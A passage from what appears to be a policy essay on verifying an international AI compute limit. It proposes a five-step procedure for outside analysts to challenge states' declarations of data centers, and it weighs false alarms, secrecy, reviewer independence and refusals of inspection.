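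Satellites would be almost useless for enforcing that limit directly. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a group that size is about 600 times smaller than the 10,000 H100-equivalents at which Koopmanschap and Barten think detection starts to fail. Outside analysts could still find large violations, but under this plan the agencies could use their findings or ignore them. The council would start with only two governments, so an analyst whose evidence embarrassed both would have no other member to take it to.

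Scher and Thiergart would start with a state's own report. Inspectors would check it by visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras to make sure no chips were removed. This would test whether the report was correct much better than pictures could, but inspectors would still need a reason to visit a building the state had not declared.

### A procedure for outside challenges

An agreement could give outside analysts a way to supply that reason without letting them order an inspection. A workable version might have five steps:

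1. **Submission.** Any person or group outside government may send a challenge to the agreement's secretariat, including people in the accused state. They disclose their funders and the origin of any tip. The secretariat can keep their names secret if they would be in danger.
2. **Evidence.** The challenge identifies the part of the declaration that it disputes and gives something inspectors can check, such as coordinates or a serial number. It rests on at least two kinds of evidence, and other people must be able to obtain it. The submitters also describe where else they searched and what innocent explanations they considered.
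3. **Review.** The secretariat picks five analysts by lot from a standing list, each from a different country. They have ten days to repeat the work, using pictures they buy themselves. If at least three find the challenge credible, it goes to the state.
4. **Reply.** The state has 14 days to answer. It may show sensitive material to the secretariat alone.
5. **Inspection.** If the answer is missing or inadequate, inspectors visit within a week unless two-thirds of the member states vote to stop them. They check only the disputed point and publish whether the declaration was right about it.

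The last step uses the same default as the chemical weapons ban, but here the secretariat would act after a credible challenge, so no government would have to start the dispute.

A month is long enough for a state to remove the chips from a building. To reduce this risk, the secretariat could order daily pictures of the site as soon as a challenge arrived, and analysts could agree not to publish until the review ended, in return for a guaranteed right to publish afterwards. Security researchers often make similar arrangements with software companies. If the state removed the chips anyway, inspectors would still find an undeclared building with an electricity supply and cooling for 100 MW, which the state would have to explain.

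An undeclared site with known coordinates would easily pass the second step if the analysts had a picture and, for example, a construction tender. An estimate of 150 MW based only on cooling equipment would not pass, but it might if an estimate from the site's substation matched it. Even then, the reviewers should probably ask for electricity records before anyone visited the site. The gap of 200,000 chips doesn't identify a place to inspect, so the secretariat could only ask the state about it. A serial number missing from the list would be enough to demand an explanation, and also a visit if the filing named the building.

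An obvious objection is that people could file nuisance claims. A company could challenge a competitor's sites, and a government could encourage friendly groups to flood the secretariat. Honest analysts would also raise false alarms. If a state truthfully declared 100 sites, a method with a 6% false alarm rate would wrongly flag about six of them. If two methods had that rate and made unrelated mistakes, on average fewer than one site would be flagged by both. But each method also misses half of the sites that have 150 MW when the state declared 100 MW, so requiring both would catch only a quarter of them. It would be reasonable to let the secretariat ask a question on the basis of one kind of evidence and require two kinds for an inspection.

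The secretariat could also publish each group's record of confirmed and rejected challenges and put groups with many rejections at the back of the queue. After some years, these records would provide a measured error rate for outside analysts, which does not exist now.

The risk to secrets is harder to deal with. Baker and colleagues warn that unrestrained verification could expose sensitive information and concentrate power. An inspector who walks through a data center can learn what a company has bought and perhaps who its customers are. Some sites will belong to armed forces. A public list of data centers would also help anyone planning to attack one. Inspectors could limit what they learn by answering narrow questions, such as whether the electricity meter shows more than the declared power.

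States would probably insist on declaring some sites confidentially. Outside analysts could not then tell whether a building they found was undeclared or just unpublished, so they would have to ask the secretariat to check it against the secret list. Someone could abuse this by submitting hundreds of addresses to learn which were on the list. The secretariat should therefore answer only after the reviewers find a challenge credible, and even then it might sometimes have to reveal that a secret site is a data center. A state that cannot accept this for its military sites will want to exclude them from the declaration, which would make them a very good place to hide chips.

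Governments might also try to steer the process by having an intelligence agency pass a tip to a friendly research group, as some government may have done with the exiles who announced the Natanz site. The procedure should require challengers to disclose where such a tip came from and provide evidence that holds up without it. It should not reject these challenges automatically, since the Natanz site did exist.

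Reviewers are a weaker point, because a Chinese analyst may not be free to sign a finding against China and an American one may hope for a US government job. Choosing reviewers by lot makes it harder for a government to arrange a friendly panel, and deciding by simple majority prevents any one member from blocking a case. But if governments control who gets onto the standing list, they can fill it with people who will never challenge them. Universities and scientific academies in several countries could nominate some of the members, though not all academies are independent of their governments.

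A state can still refuse to let the inspectors in. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could make refusal itself a violation, so the inspectors would not have to prove what was inside the building. The other members would then have to decide how to respond, a question that Koopmanschap and Barten leave to future work.
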